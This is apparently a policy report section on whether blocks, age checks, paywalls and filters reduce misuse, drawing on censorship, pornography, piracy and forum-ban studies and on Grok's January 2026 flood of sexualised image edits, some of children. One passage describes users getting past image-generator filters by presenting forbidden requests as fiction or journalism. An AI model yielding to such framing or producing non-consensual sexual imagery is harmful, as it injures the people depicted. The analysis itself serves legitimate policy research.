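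The European Union's ban on the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik, earlier that month, led to even less substitution on Twitter. Caesmann, Grigoletto and Gschwent (2026), in *Censorship in Democracy*, compared users in EU countries with users outside the EU and found that pro-Russia posting fell by 13.6% in the EU. Other regular posters of pro-Russia material reduced their own output by 14.5% instead of filling the gap. Caesmann and colleagues favour the explanation that RT and Sputnik had supplied these users with ready-made stories, so pro-Russia posts took more work to write after the ban. Their data cover only the two weeks after the ban, which gave users little time to find new sources.

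These results suggest that the effect of removing something depends partly on how many others relied on it. The same may be true of generators. Removing a nudifier that has its own model doesn't affect its competitors, but removing a model that twenty nudifiers share affects all of them until they find another.

### From readers to misusers

The evidence from China transfers poorly to generators in one respect. Nearly half of the internet users in the 2015 survey did not know the firewall existed, and the Beijing students underestimated the value of what it blocked. This ignorance makes censorship more effective. A man looking for a way to undress a photograph of a colleague already knows what he wants, so friction can slow him down but cannot work by keeping him unaware.

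Someone who wants a fake nude may also want it more than most people want foreign news. In the Beijing experiment, 77% of the men and 62% of the women used the tool to view pornography at least once, although they knew it kept logs. These figures can only cover students who had activated it. Students who ignored the *New York Times* still looked at other material behind the firewall. Roberts told Chen that porous censorship tends to fail when the censor blocks entertainment, because people will spend time looking for it. Curiosity about a fake nude seems closer to entertainment than to politics.

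VKontakte's users also knew what they were losing, and they still posted less. But they could move to Facebook, which offered much the same thing and was harmless from the Ukrainian government's point of view, so the policy succeeded partly because users had a substitute. For someone who wants a sexual picture of a particular woman, the only close substitute is another tool that makes one. If a similar nudifier remained open, meeting Golovchenko's second condition, users would leave the blocked one but the number of victims would stay the same. Legal pornography might attract a few people who are merely curious, though none of these studies tested that.

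A barrier that some people get past can also be good enough for a censor but not for a victim. The Chinese government can tolerate 5% of city dwellers reading whatever they like, because a scattered minority is little threat to it. With non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), even a few misusers can do serious harm, since one picture passed round an office can be enough to hurt the woman depicted. If friction stops 60% of equally active misusers, it prevents about 60% of the harm, but the other 40% do as much damage as they would have done anyway.

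The Ukrainian figures are less encouraging when read this way. In the first month, nearly everyone still got in, but they posted less often. A few seconds' delay at each login adds up for someone who visits a social network every day, but someone misusing a generator may need to get in only once. If a similar obstacle cut a nudifier's traffic by 60% because the same people visited less often, the number of people holding a fake nude of someone they know might hardly change.

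Many misusers are probably casual, and they resemble the survey respondents who said that getting past the firewall was too much bother. The later Ukrainian data offer some support for this. Most ordinary VKontakte users eventually stopped posting, even though the obstacle was small and legal to avoid, and those who stayed had the strongest attachment to the site. The first month's logins also came from people with accounts, friends and years of habit. A boy who has never used a nudifier has none of these, so an obstacle might put him off more easily than it put off an established VKontakte user. The argument for obstacles is weaker for a stalker or an extortionist, who resembles the ideological accounts that stayed.

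Public opinion may make barriers on generators easier to maintain than censorship. Roberts found that people in China largely opposed censorship of online communication but supported government regulation of pornography, spam and false information. A regime that censors through fear has to publicise a rule that many people resent, while a government can publicise a ban on nudifiers freely, which may make the ban a better deterrent.

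## When suppression draws attention to what it hides

Publicity can also work against a ban. A government that announces the closure of a nudifier tells everyone who reads the announcement that nudifiers exist. When an attempt to suppress something draws more attention to it, this is called the Streisand effect. A block can also backfire without increasing interest in what it blocks. People may get a VPN to keep using a service they are used to, and the VPN then gives them access to other blocked sites. Hobbs and Roberts call this the gateway effect.

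In the cost model of misuse, the Streisand effect raises v, the value people place on what is suppressed, or makes it known to people who had never considered it. The gateway effect lowers c, the cost of reaching everything else behind the same kind of barrier.

### A house in Malibu

In 2003 the singer and actress Barbra Streisand sued Kenneth Adelman for $50 million for invasion of privacy. Adelman was photographing the whole Californian coast from a helicopter to record erosion, and one of his thousands of pictures showed Streisand's clifftop house. According to *The Streisand Effect and Censorship Backfire* (Jansen and Martin, 2015), the picture had only six downloads before the lawsuit, two of them by Streisand's lawyers, and more than 420,000 in the month after it.

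Streisand tried to file the suit under seal, which might have kept it out of the news, but the lawyers apparently made a mistake, according to Techdirt's *Twenty Years Ago Today* (2023). Techdirt's founder, Mike Masnick, coined the term "Streisand effect" in January 2005 while writing about another legal threat, over a photograph of a urinal at a beach resort.

*Exploring the Streisand effect*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives several reasons why suppression can draw attention to what it hides. People find a fight interesting whatever it is about. They also infer that nobody would go to the trouble of hiding something worthless, and some look because they resent being told not to. All of these reasons probably played a part in 2009, when the commodity trader Trafigura obtained an injunction that stopped the British press from reporting a parliamentary question about toxic waste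 in the Ivory Coast, or mentioning the injunction itself. *The Guardian* reported only that it could not report a question. Twitter users worked out overnight what the question was, and Trafigura gave up by midday.

### Why the famous cases mislead

Nobody can work out from such stories how often suppression backfires. Jansen and Martin point out that the stories have no control group, because the most successful censorship is the kind nobody hears about. They argue that the more powerful side usually wins, and that schools and workplaces ban things all the time without uproar.

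Sometimes a suppressed story comes out later, and people can then see how well the suppression worked. Journalists and activists began publishing details of Echelon, a surveillance system run by the United States and four allies, in the 1970s and 1980s, but most of the public knew nothing about it until Edward Snowden leaked documents on American surveillance in 2013.

*Exploring the Streisand effect* also criticizes press coverage for returning to the same ten or so examples. Google receives a vast number of requests to take down links, and almost none of them draws public attention. The post quotes someone's summary that "most people respond to cease and desist letters by ceasing and desisting". The author guesses that backfires big enough to reach the national news are very rare.

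A better test would follow many suppressed things, including obscure ones, and compare them with similar things that nobody had tried to suppress. Book bans in the United States come close to allowing such a test.

### What happened to banned books

*Book Bans in American Libraries* (Ananthakrishnan, Basavaraj and colleagues, 2025) uses lending records from January 2021 to June 2022, from a company that supplies libraries in 38 states. During that time, school districts and public libraries in 24 of those states banned 468 of the titles in the data. The study compares lending of the 25 most often banned titles, before and after each one's first ban, with lending of 349 books on other subjects that had been about as popular. The first bans came in different months for different titles, which makes it less likely that another event explains the result.

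In the six months after the first ban, lending of the 25 banned books rose by about 12% relative to the comparison books, and by 11% even in states that had banned nothing. The increase came from books by less established authors and books that were discussed a lot on Twitter. Books by well-established authors had no measurable increase, presumably because readers already knew about them. Records from Seattle's public library suggest that some of the new readers were children, whom the bans were supposed to protect.

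For the other 443 titles, about 95% of the banned books, the estimated effect was about 1% and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. School boards had mostly removed these books in batches of eight or more, and newspapers and Twitter users paid them much less attention.

This probably explains why another study, *Book bans as political action* (Goncalves, Langrock and colleagues, 2024), found that bans did not tend to increase sales. Google searches for the books hardly changed either, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Most U.S. Book Bans Target Children's Literature Featuring Diverse Characters*. Spoon, one of the researchers, told the University of Colorado Boulder that few people were reading these books to begin with and that not many would know about the bans.

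The 12% figure may combine less reading by children in the districts that removed a book with more reading by everyone else, because Ananthakrishnan and colleagues could not see lending at individual libraries. The bans were also local, so anyone who became curious could borrow the book in the next town. The researchers say their results do not show what a federal ban would do. If a government closed a nudifier completely, people who heard about it could not use it, although they might look for another one.

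### Punishing well-known people

Arrests can attract attention too. Pan and Siegel (2020), in *How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent*, identified 36 well-known Saudis with active Twitter accounts whom the government had imprisoned in connection with their online activity. They analysed more than 300 million tweets from 2010 to 2017, along with Google searches for the prisoners' names. Arabic speakers rated samples of the tweets as critical, neutral or supportive, and the researchers converted these ratings to a scale from −1 to 1.

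Prison did quieten the 25 people whom the government had released by the end of the study, who tweeted less even a year later. Their average rating on the Saudi regime rose from −0.7 in the month before arrest to +0.15 in the month after release, then became negative again, but less so than before arrest.

By contrast, a sample of about 30,000 people who had engaged with the prisoners became more critical of the government, although not all the changes were statistically significant. The prisoners' tweets averaged 13 retweets each in the year before the arrest and 60 in the year after release. Google searches for their names jumped immediately after the arrests but soon returned to normal. Similar public figures who had not been arrested continued to criticise the government.

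Pan and Siegel think the arrests did not change what other people believed about their own risk. Each follower was one of a very large number of people, and prominent critics already knew the government could imprison them at any time. In the cost model, p and F rose for the prisoners and hardly anyone else. Pan and Siegel suggest that arresting ordinary users might deter more people, because observers would learn something about their own chances of arrest.

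Users of generators may likewise learn more about their own risk from the conviction of an ordinary nineteen-year-old than from the arrest of a man who ran a notorious site. A similar backlash among followers seems less likely, because the Saudis had supporters who believed in their causes, while the operator of a nudifier mainly has customers.

### The block that taught people to use a VPN

The Chinese government blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, the third day of large protests in Hong Kong, reportedly to stop pictures of police using tear gas from reaching the mainland. Hobbs and Roberts studied the block's effects through posts tagged with a location in mainland China. After the block, anyone posting from there must have been using a VPN or a similar tool.

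Hobbs and Roberts's sample contained an average of 6,368 Instagram users a day before China blocked the app and 3,376 after. The block cut use by almost half and attracted no new users, so there was no Streisand effect. But 53% of users carried on, which is striking because few people in China had ever used a VPN. Those who carried on tended to be the people who had received the most likes and comments. Hobbs and Roberts estimate, very roughly, that 8 to 16 million people got past the firewall to keep using Instagram.

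Many of them had to get a VPN first. VPN Express rose from the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China on the day before the block to the sixth on the day of the block.

The new VPN users could now open sites that the government had blocked years earlier. The number of people in China creating Twitter accounts rose by more than 600% on the day of the block. Almost 80% of the first accounts these users followed belonged to entertainers, artists or athletes. At first they hardly mentioned politics in Hong Kong, but by their second day on the site they were discussing it about as much as established users in China. Views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages also rose, including pages about the 1989 crackdown in Tiananmen Square and a list of the websites that China blocks.

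The protests alone could have caused all this, but Hobbs and Roberts give two reasons to doubt it. Twitter use in China did not rise noticeably when the protests began on 26 September, but did when the block came three days later. It also did not jump in Hong Kong, where the protests were happening but Instagram was still available. The Wikipedia figures are weaker evidence because they include readers all over the world.

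Some of the effect lasted. When the dissident Liu Xiaobo died in July 2017, the people tweeting about it included about three times as many users from the week after the block as normal sign-up rates would predict. Sign-ups that week had been about six times their usual level, so the average newcomer was only about half as likely as other users to tweet about his death. But the block brought in enough newcomers to increase the total number of people who did.

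The Chinese government made VPNs harder to use over the following months, though Hobbs and Roberts cannot say whether this was a response. It had taken longer with Google, slowing it down for about four years before blocking it completely in 2014. When a service gets worse gradually, its users have time to drift away, and there is no particular day on which they need a VPN.

### Which barriers on generators might backfire

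Suppression is more likely to backfire when it is sudden, because it interrupts people in the middle of something, and when the blocked service is popular, especially if nothing else can replace it. Ukrainians who lost VKontakte could go to Facebook, but Instagram had no close equivalent in China. These conditions matter mostly for the gateway effect, while visibility and sympathy for the target matter more for the Streisand effect. Hobbs and Roberts add that people must have little to fear from getting round the block.

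A refusal by an image generator meets few of these conditions. Only one person sees it, the rest of the service still works, and newspapers have no victim of censorship to write about. *Exploring the Streisand effect* also points out that someone who is always secretive reveals little by keeping any one thing secret. Similarly, a generator that refuses thousands of requests a day, many of them harmless, gives users little idea which ones would have produced something worth having.

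Withdrawing a feature that people already use is riskier than never offering it, because they have a habit to protect. xAI, for example, took image generation away from most of Grok's users in one day. A provider that intends to restrict something would therefore do better to restrict it at launch. Broad filters could also lead people to tools that make misuse easier. An illustrator who can no longer draw nudes with a hosted model might install an open-weight one, which could also make fake nudes of a colleague. None of these studies tested this, and most illustrators would never misuse the tool, but anyone tempted to would already have it installed.

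A sudden national block of a popular chatbot would meet most of the conditions, since millions of people would lose it on the same day for reasons unrelated to how they used it. The gateway effect also depends on how easily people can switch to a substitute. When Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline in the country in 2023, other chatbots already existed, and there are more now, so people who use a chatbot mainly for its answers can use another. A British block on X over Grok's pictures would have been more like the Instagram case, because people cannot take their followers to another site. Many would probably have got a VPN to keep reading the news or talking to friends, and the same VPN would have opened any nudifier blocked only in Britain.

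A ban on nudifiers risks advertising them, though it would win them little sympathy and push few innocent people towards VPNs. *Exploring the Streisand effect* describes a diving company that sued a forum over claims that its equipment was unsafe. The lawsuit never made the national news, but scuba divers heard about it, and only their opinion mattered to the company. Similarly, a report that names a nudifier can do harm even if almost none of its readers are interested. If a million people read it and one in 2,000 tries the site, the site gains 500 users. The book-ban results suggest that obscure sites would gain the most from the attention.

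Some researchers who study nudifiers leave the names of the sites out of their publications for this reason. They can still report how many sites there are, what they charge and which companies host them, and give the names privately to regulators, app stores or payment companies. Readers can infer from the omission that such sites exist, but anyone who wanted a nudifier could already have found that out by searching.

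Governments could do something similar by publicising the offence and the penalty without naming the tool. This is harder for governments than for researchers, because a prosecution usually puts the site's name on the public record, and companies can't obey a blocking order without knowing what to block. Keeping the order secret would bring back Trafigura's problem, since a secret order is much more newsworthy than a nudifier.

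## Where users go when a site or service is blocked

When a blocking order names a site, its users can get round the block, usually with a VPN (circumvention), switch to a similar site (substitution), or give up. A government can reduce circumvention by making the block harder to evade, but substitution falls only if the other sites are also blocked or become harder to find. The best measurements of how many people do each come from age checks on pornography sites. Most users of these sites are adults doing something legal, so their behaviour is only a rough guide to that of people who misuse generators. But they had to choose between a checked site and an unchecked one, and researchers could observe their choices.

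### Searches after the American age-check laws

Since January 2023, when Louisiana's law took effect, 25 US states have required websites with a large share of pornography to verify that visitors are adults, typically with a government identity document. The biggest site, Pornhub, checked ages in Louisiana but blocked all visitors in nearly all the other states. Its largest rival, XVideos, which is based in the Czech Republic, carried on as before. The laws required only friction, but in most places Pornhub's response turned them into a ban that users could get around.

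In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of age-verification laws on searches with Google Trends, which reports how often people in each state search for a term, on a scale where 100 is the term's busiest week. To estimate how often people in Louisiana would have searched without the law, they built a synthetic control, a weighted blend of other states whose searches had moved like Louisiana's during 2022. For Pornhub, the blend was 31% Alabama, 16% Oklahoma, 15% each of Maryland and Illinois, 13% Delaware and small amounts of five others. The estimated effect is any gap that opened between Louisiana and the blend after the law came into force. For all the states together, they used a related method that estimates shared trends instead of fixed weights.

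Over the first three months of a law, searches for Pornhub were 51% lower than expected, searches for XVideos were 48% higher and searches for VPNs were 24% higher. Pornhub had started with about three times as many searches as XVideos, so XVideos gained a little under a third of what Pornhub lost. Lang and colleagues put the net fall at about two-thirds of Pornhub's own.

They registered their predictions in advance and reran the analysis in 3,200 versions. Every version that dated the change from the day a law took effect agreed with the predictions. The data are weaker, because the two sites have only about 40% of the market. The net figure leaves out people who went to other sites, and searches for the word "porn" rose by 4%. Google also locates people by their internet address, so a Texan who connects through a VPN server in another state drops out of the Texas figures. Some of the apparent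 fall in searches for Pornhub may therefore come from people who were still using it.

Louisiana also offers a rough comparison of friction with a block. Pornhub stayed open there to anyone who passed an age check, which users could do without revealing their identity to the site. Searches for Pornhub still fell by about 35 points on Google's scale, compared with an average of 34 across all the states, most of which had lost access completely. VPN searches rose by about 5 points in Louisiana, too small a change to distinguish from chance, compared with 13 on average. On this evidence, an age check deterred about as many searchers as a block did and led fewer of them to look for a VPN. However, one state can't settle much, and search data don't show whether people reached the site.

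### The same laws, measured in hours

Search data can't separate circumvention from giving up, because either one can make a search disappear. Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, came closer to separating them with a panel of about 550,000 Americans who had installed software that records which websites they visit and for how long. The software keeps recording when a VPN is on, and the panel lists each device under its owner's home area, not its current internet address. Brown and colleagues compared devices in each blocked state with devices in states that Pornhub had not blocked, or had not blocked yet, from 16 weeks before the block to eight weeks after it.

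For every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 most popular pornography sites:

- about 50 were already on sites that never complied, and stayed there
- about 30 continued on the blocked sites
- about 10 moved from blocked sites to sites that had not complied
- about 10 stopped.

The laws therefore cut total viewing by about 10%. Time on Pornhub fell by 54%, close to the fall in searches, so measuring only Pornhub would make the laws look about five times as effective as they were.

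Circumvention was about three times as common as substitution, though the search data might suggest the opposite. However, Brown and colleagues inferred VPN use from the time that people in blocked states still spent on blocked sites, rather than observing it directly. Some of that time could have been spent on Pornhub's notice explaining the closure. They think that share is small, because visits to the notice should have declined as people learned about the block, but the time spent on blocked sites did not.

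People who left the blocked sites moved about half of the time they had spent there to other adult sites and dropped the rest. This diversion ratio of about 50% is higher than the 31% implied by the searches. Almost all of the diverted time went to XVideos and XNXX, another large site. Brown and colleagues had data on more than 200,000 adult sites and found no meaningful movement to obscure ones.

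The panel includes only adults, misses private browsing, and consists mostly of desktop computers, although Pornhub reports that 92% of its American visits come from phones. Brown and colleagues tried to infer what teenagers did, but the evidence conflicts. People aged 18 to 24 cut their viewing less than those aged 25 to 44, mainly because more of them got round the block, but viewing fell more on computers in homes with children than on those in homes without.

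### The British age checks

Britain began enforcing age checks for pornography on 25 July 2025, and far more sites complied than in the United States. According to the *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) by Ofcom, the communications regulator, the ten most popular sites and most of the top 100 now have checks. Daily visitors to about 21,000 adult sites fell by roughly a third.

That is more than three times the American reduction, and broader coverage is a plausible reason, but the two figures measure different things. Ofcom's data count visitors to each site separately, so if someone who used to visit three sites a day now proves their age on one and visits only that one, the data show a fall of two-thirds, even if the person watches just as much. The data also miss people who turned on a VPN before they started browsing, and there is no comparison group. Daily users of VPN apps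 rose from 1.2 million before the checks to 2.2 million and stayed there, though nobody knows how many of the extra million wanted a VPN for pornography.

The choice of measure matters for single sites too. The BBC's *Pornhub says UK visitors down 77% since age checks came in* reports both the company's own figure, which the BBC could not verify, and a fall of almost half in Google searches for the site. A British visitor who connects through a foreign server still uses Pornhub but would not appear in its British total.

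Some people moved to sites without checks. Ofcom tracked 17 of these sites and found that ten gained visitors, with one going from nearly 10,000 a day to about 25,000. Since January 2026, the number of top-100 sites with checks has fallen steadily as sites without them have climbed the rankings. Ofcom concluded that the checks work on individual sites that apply them properly, but "not yet at an overall sector level".

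Children's behaviour is the more interesting evidence here, since age checks are supposed to stop them entirely. Ofcom's *Children’s Passive Online Measurement Pornography services* (2026) recorded which sites 701 children aged 8 to 14 opened on their own devices. In a month, 54 of them opened a pornography site. About half of these opened only sites with age checks, and 87% of visits lasted under 30 seconds. This suggests that many children met a check and left, but 62% tried more than one site, and 121 of the 257 sites they opened had no check.

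Five children had also taken part in an earlier round of the study, before most of the checks. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to eight. One 14-year-old boy, who had used only Pornhub in the first round, opened 25 sites in the second and spent about twice as long on them in total. Five children are too few to generalise from, but the boy's case shows how a barrier can reduce visits to one site without better protecting the person it was meant to stop.

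### Blocking one pirate site, then many

Piracy gives a cleaner test of how the breadth of blocking matters, because British courts ordered blocks on first one site and later many. Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, studied three rounds of court orders requiring internet providers to block pirate film and television sites. The first, in May 2012, covered only The Pirate Bay, then the dominant site. The second covered 19 sites in late 2013, and the third 53 in November 2014. The researchers compared people who had used the blocked sites heavily with people who had used them little or not at all.

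Blocking The Pirate Bay did not increase legal viewing. Its users made more visits to other pirate sites and to VPN sites. After each of two later, larger rounds of blocking, people who had used the blocked sites increased their use of paid legal services such as Netflix by 7% to 12%. The courts had not blocked every pirate site, but finding one that still worked took longer by then, and for some people a subscription had become easier than looking for one.

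In terms of the worked example, the first order removed tool A while B was still easy to reach, and the later orders made B harder to reach. Improvements in legal services between 2012 and 2014 may explain some of the difference, although the comparison with people who rarely used the blocked sites should remove most of that effect.

A government or company can also discourage people from using B by making it harder to find. In *Do Search Engines Influence Media Piracy?*, Sivan, Smith and Telang (2014) asked people to look for a film with a search engine whose results they had rearranged. People were more likely to obtain the film legally when legal links were near the top, and more likely to pirate it when pirate links were. This held even for people whose first search terms suggested they meant to pirate it. When legal links came first, the pirate links were still available further down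 the results.

In Britain, where pornography sites must check users' ages, about a third of first-page Google results for general pornography searches in May 2026 led to sites that neither checked ages nor blocked British users. Ofcom found at least one such site in 90% of the searches it tried. About 30% of children's visits to pornography sites started from a search engine. Google and Bing have since agreed to work with Ofcom on the problem.

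### Whether fake nudes have a legal alternative

A film on Netflix is the same film as the pirated copy, which is illegal only because of how the viewer got it. Pornhub is also the same site after an age check. But non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) can have no licensed version, because the lack of consent is what makes it wrong.

The closest legal substitutes for sexual deepfakes are ordinary pornography and sexual images of invented people, which some AI tools make. Both are abundant, but demand for deepfakes persists. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025) studied three forums where people shared or requested sexual deepfakes. All three also had sections for many other kinds of pornography. After the large deepfake site MrDeepfakes closed, activity in the forums' deepfake sections still grew relative to the other sections.

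How many users a legal alternative could attract probably depends on their motives, which Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro say include curiosity and revenge. Someone curious about what an AI tool can do may be satisfied with a picture of nobody in particular, but someone who wants revenge needs a picture of the victim.

A block can still help when there is no legal alternative. The piracy studies count legal viewing because film companies want paying customers, but a victim benefits just as much when a misuser gives up. Some viewers in Brown and colleagues' study seem to have done something like that. Of the time viewers stopped spending on adult sites, less than half moved to the three social networks with adult content that the researchers checked, although those estimates are imprecise. Because NCII has no legal alternative to draw users away from the next illegal site, a block has to rely more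 on making that site hard to reach.

### What happens when a community closes

Many people who misuse generators also belong to forums where they request images and learn how to make them. Closing a forum breaks up a group as well as removing a tool. Researchers have studied such closures most closely on Reddit, a site made up of thousands of user-run discussion boards.

In 2015 Reddit closed several boards for harassment, including r/fatpeoplehate, which mocked overweight people, and r/CoonTown, a racist one. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) analysed more than 100 million posts and comments and found that more of the boards' users than expected stopped using Reddit. Those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%. Many moved to other boards on Reddit, but hate speech there did not rise significantly, so the closures displaced little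 hate speech within Reddit.

Users who left Reddit could have continued the same behaviour elsewhere, which data from Reddit alone can't show. In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2021) followed two banned boards to the websites that their members set up to replace them. The boards were r/The_Donald, for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels, for men who blame women for their lack of a sex life. Both communities had fewer posts, active users and newcomers after the move. But the language of the Trump supporters who moved became more toxic and showed more signs of radicalisation, while the incel community did not show the same change.

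The loss of newcomers matters most for generators. A board on a popular site attracts people who came for something else, while people have to look for a separate website. If closing a deepfake forum works the same way, it should reduce the number of people who start making fakes more than the number who already make them. The remaining group might be smaller but worse, which matters if its members make most of the pictures.

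These groups also had names, leaders and a sense of belonging, which gave members a reason to move together. The customers of a nudifier have never met each other, so they have less reason to stay together after a closure, but they also lose less by going to a competitor.

### What makes a net fall more likely

The studies suggest that whether a barrier reduces total use depends on how many substitutes exist, how easily people find them and how many of them the barrier covers. The American figures allow a rough estimate of how much coverage matters. On the sites that complied, about 59% of viewing time continued despite the block, 21% moved elsewhere and 21% stopped. If all 25 sites had complied and their users had behaved in the same way, the viewers who moved would have had no other popular site to use, so they would have either stopped or got a VPN. Total viewing would then have fallen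 by between 20% and 40%, compared with the 10% that Brown and colleagues measured.

Most viewing would still have continued through VPNs. Brown and colleagues suggest that phones and computers could confirm the user's age on the device. A VPN would not get around this check, but users could still switch to a site that ignored it.

A blocked generator has many substitutes if one counts websites, but fewer if one counts the models they run on. Ding and Suresh's figure of about 200 nudifier programs is probably out of date, and a new one costs little to set up. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared ten popular families of open-weight video model, and four of them accounted for about 91% of the search results for sexual variants on Civitai and on a site that archives its models. However, the archive exists so that people can still get models Civitai has taken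 down, so users would already have a substitute if Civitai closed.

Suppliers shared by many sites can also restrict them all at once. An audit of 85 nudifier sites found that the same two companies served most of them. If those companies stopped serving such sites, they would affect more substitutes at once than dozens of separate blocking orders. Ofcom's enforcement shows how slow it is to act site by site. By July 2026, it had opened investigations covering 88 adult services, 73% of which had added age checks or blocked British users. Ofcom estimates that people in Britain visit around 20,000 such services.

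## Paywalls, accounts and refusals on hosted image generators

One company can change the terms of a hosted image generator for all its users in a day, whereas Ofcom has to pursue thousands of adult sites separately. xAI changed Grok's terms twice in January 2026, first by charging for pictures and then by refusing to make some of them. Other companies had already tried waiting lists, accounts and fees.

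### What a provider can demand

A provider has seven main controls, and each costs a misuser something different.

| Control | What it costs a misuser | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | An email address and a few minutes | A second address is just as easy to get |
| Payment | A fee and some billing details | Anyone who wants the picture badly will pay |
| Usage limit | Waiting, or opening more accounts | One picture may be all they need |
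| Prompt filter, which checks the request | Time spent rewording it | Harmless words can describe a sexual edit |
| Output filter, which checks the picture | Repeated attempts | The provider decides what counts as sexual |
| Suspension | The account and any fee already paid | It means little if a new account is free |
| Traceability | A chance of exposure or prosecution | Somebody has to use the records |

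In the cost model, the first five controls raise c, the cost of misuse, and the last two affect p, the chance of a penalty, and F, its size. The effect of some controls also depends on others. Suspension, for example, is a stronger deterrent on a paid service, because the user needs another way to pay before coming back.

Filters don't remove a model's ability to produce the images they block. According to an article from The Conversation, republished by the South African technology site Stuff, image models learn patterns for bodies and clothing, and because clothed and unclothed bodies have similar shapes, changing one into the other takes only a small adjustment. Companies add rules and filters after training to block certain pictures, but users can sometimes get past these by "jailbreaking", which means presenting a forbidden request as something the filter allows, such as fiction or journalism.

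OpenAI combined several controls when it launched DALL-E 2 in April 2022. People had to join a waiting list, which the company kept until September, and for most of that time they could not upload photographs of real faces to edit. OpenAI had also filtered the model's training data, which made misuse harder for people who got in. But from August, anyone could download Stable Diffusion instead.

The image generator Midjourney stopped offering free trials in March 2023, and its chief executive, David Holz, blamed "extraordinary demand and trial abuse". The *Washington Post* connected the decision with a run of viral fakes, including pictures of Donald Trump being arrested. Holz told Gizmodo that this was a misunderstanding. He said large numbers of people had been opening throwaway accounts to get free pictures during a temporary shortage of graphics chips, and that this was bringing down the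 service for paying customers. Midjourney tried requiring an active email address, but people kept opening throwaway accounts.

Holz also implied that the political fakes came from the newest version of the model, which had never been available to free users. If so, the people who made them were already paying, and ending the trials would not have stopped them. Midjourney also added "arrested" to its list of banned words, which was a more direct response to the Trump pictures.

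### Four steps become one

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, describe the four steps that making non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) used to take:

1. Get a tool, such as a nudifier or a fine-tuned model.
2. Find a photograph of the person and upload it.
3. Generate the fake in private.
4. Publish it somewhere else.

Each step took some effort, and the gap between making a picture and publishing it gave the misuser time to reconsider. Grok on X reduced all four steps to one public request. The photograph was usually on X already, the user asked for the edit in a reply, and Grok posted the result in the same thread. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of those replies the person asking was not the author of the original post.

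*AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a briefing from the European non-profit AI Forensics, reports that X users asked Grok to undress people increasingly often during December. On 29 December X introduced a feature for altering real photographs, according to Newswav. Two days later Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) counted 311,762 images from Grok's account in the nine days before that post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December, a fourteenfold increase.

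Publicity accounts for some of the increase, so it is not a clean natural experiment in removing friction. Grok was no easier to use on 1 January than on 30 December, when the new feature was already available but the surge had not yet begun. Millions of people learned what Grok would do from Musk's post, and many more learned it from the pictures that followed.

Genevieve Oh's count is better evidence that friction mattered. Oh found that Grok produced about 85 times as many sexualised images an hour as the average for the five other leading sites, which had been available all along. But Grok differed from those sites in several ways. It was free and well known, and it gave misusers an audience that included the victim. For someone who wanted to humiliate a woman in public, Grok raised v, the value of success, as well as lowering c.

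### How many of the pictures were sexual

Most of the 4.4 million images were probably not NCII in a strict sense, but Conger and colleagues conservatively estimated that 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised pictures of women. They ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, one to find women and one to judge whether the picture was sexual, and then checked a selection by hand.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reached a higher figure by counting men and children too. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the group classed 12,995 images in a random sample of 20,000 as sexualised. The same share of the 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January would be about three million. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which implies more than 23,000 among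 all the images posted in that period.

The Center counted a picture as sexual if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. Under that definition, a woman's own beach photograph would count if she asked Grok to brighten it. The three million therefore includes some pictures that nobody would call abuse, though Bouchaud's figures on who made the requests suggest that a minority involved people's own photographs.

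### The paywall and the routes around it

Grok's image features on X had been free with daily limits, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). On 9 January, xAI restricted them to subscribers, but CNN found that the restriction applied only to people who tagged Grok in a post. Everyone could still use the free Grok app and website, as well as the "edit image" button on pictures uploaded to X.

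The website was easier to use than X had been. *Grok'd*, a rapid analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience, a research organisation, reports that the website asked for no login, bank card or proof of age beyond a tick box. A member of the Centre's staff used it to edit a childhood photograph of themselves to show them in a bikini.

In the worked example's terms, the paywall raised the price of tool A to $8 a month while tool B was a free website from the same company, so anyone who only wanted the picture could go there. The paywall did restore friction to the fourth step, because a picture from the website was private until the user published it. People who wanted the fake to appear under the woman's own post now had to pay, use the edit button or upload the picture themselves.

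The number of images Grok posted on X fell significantly after the paywall, according to Conger and colleagues. AI Forensics found that verified accounts made 22% of the images before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards. If those accounts had kept making images at the same rate and nobody else had subscribed, the paywall would have cut the public total by 78%. But 22% of the Center's three million sexualised images in eleven days would still be about 660,000, assuming that verified users' images were sexualised as often as everyone else's.

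### National blocks and the ban on bikinis

Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok on 10 January, the first country to do so, and Malaysia followed soon after. According to an article in The Conversation, such blocks stop only casual use and mainly put pressure on the company.

On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer undress real people in photographs (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that X blocked, worldwide, edits that put real people in revealing clothing, but blocked newly generated pictures of that kind only where they were illegal. Gizmodo reported that the change seemed to apply to Grok's account and the Grok tab on X. Malaysia and the Philippines later lifted their blocks on Grok.

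This sequence fits the idea that a national block works mainly by putting pressure on the provider. A government cuts off a market, the provider adds friction for all its users, and the government reopens the market. But Ofcom had opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general followed two days later, so the blocks were only part of the pressure on X.

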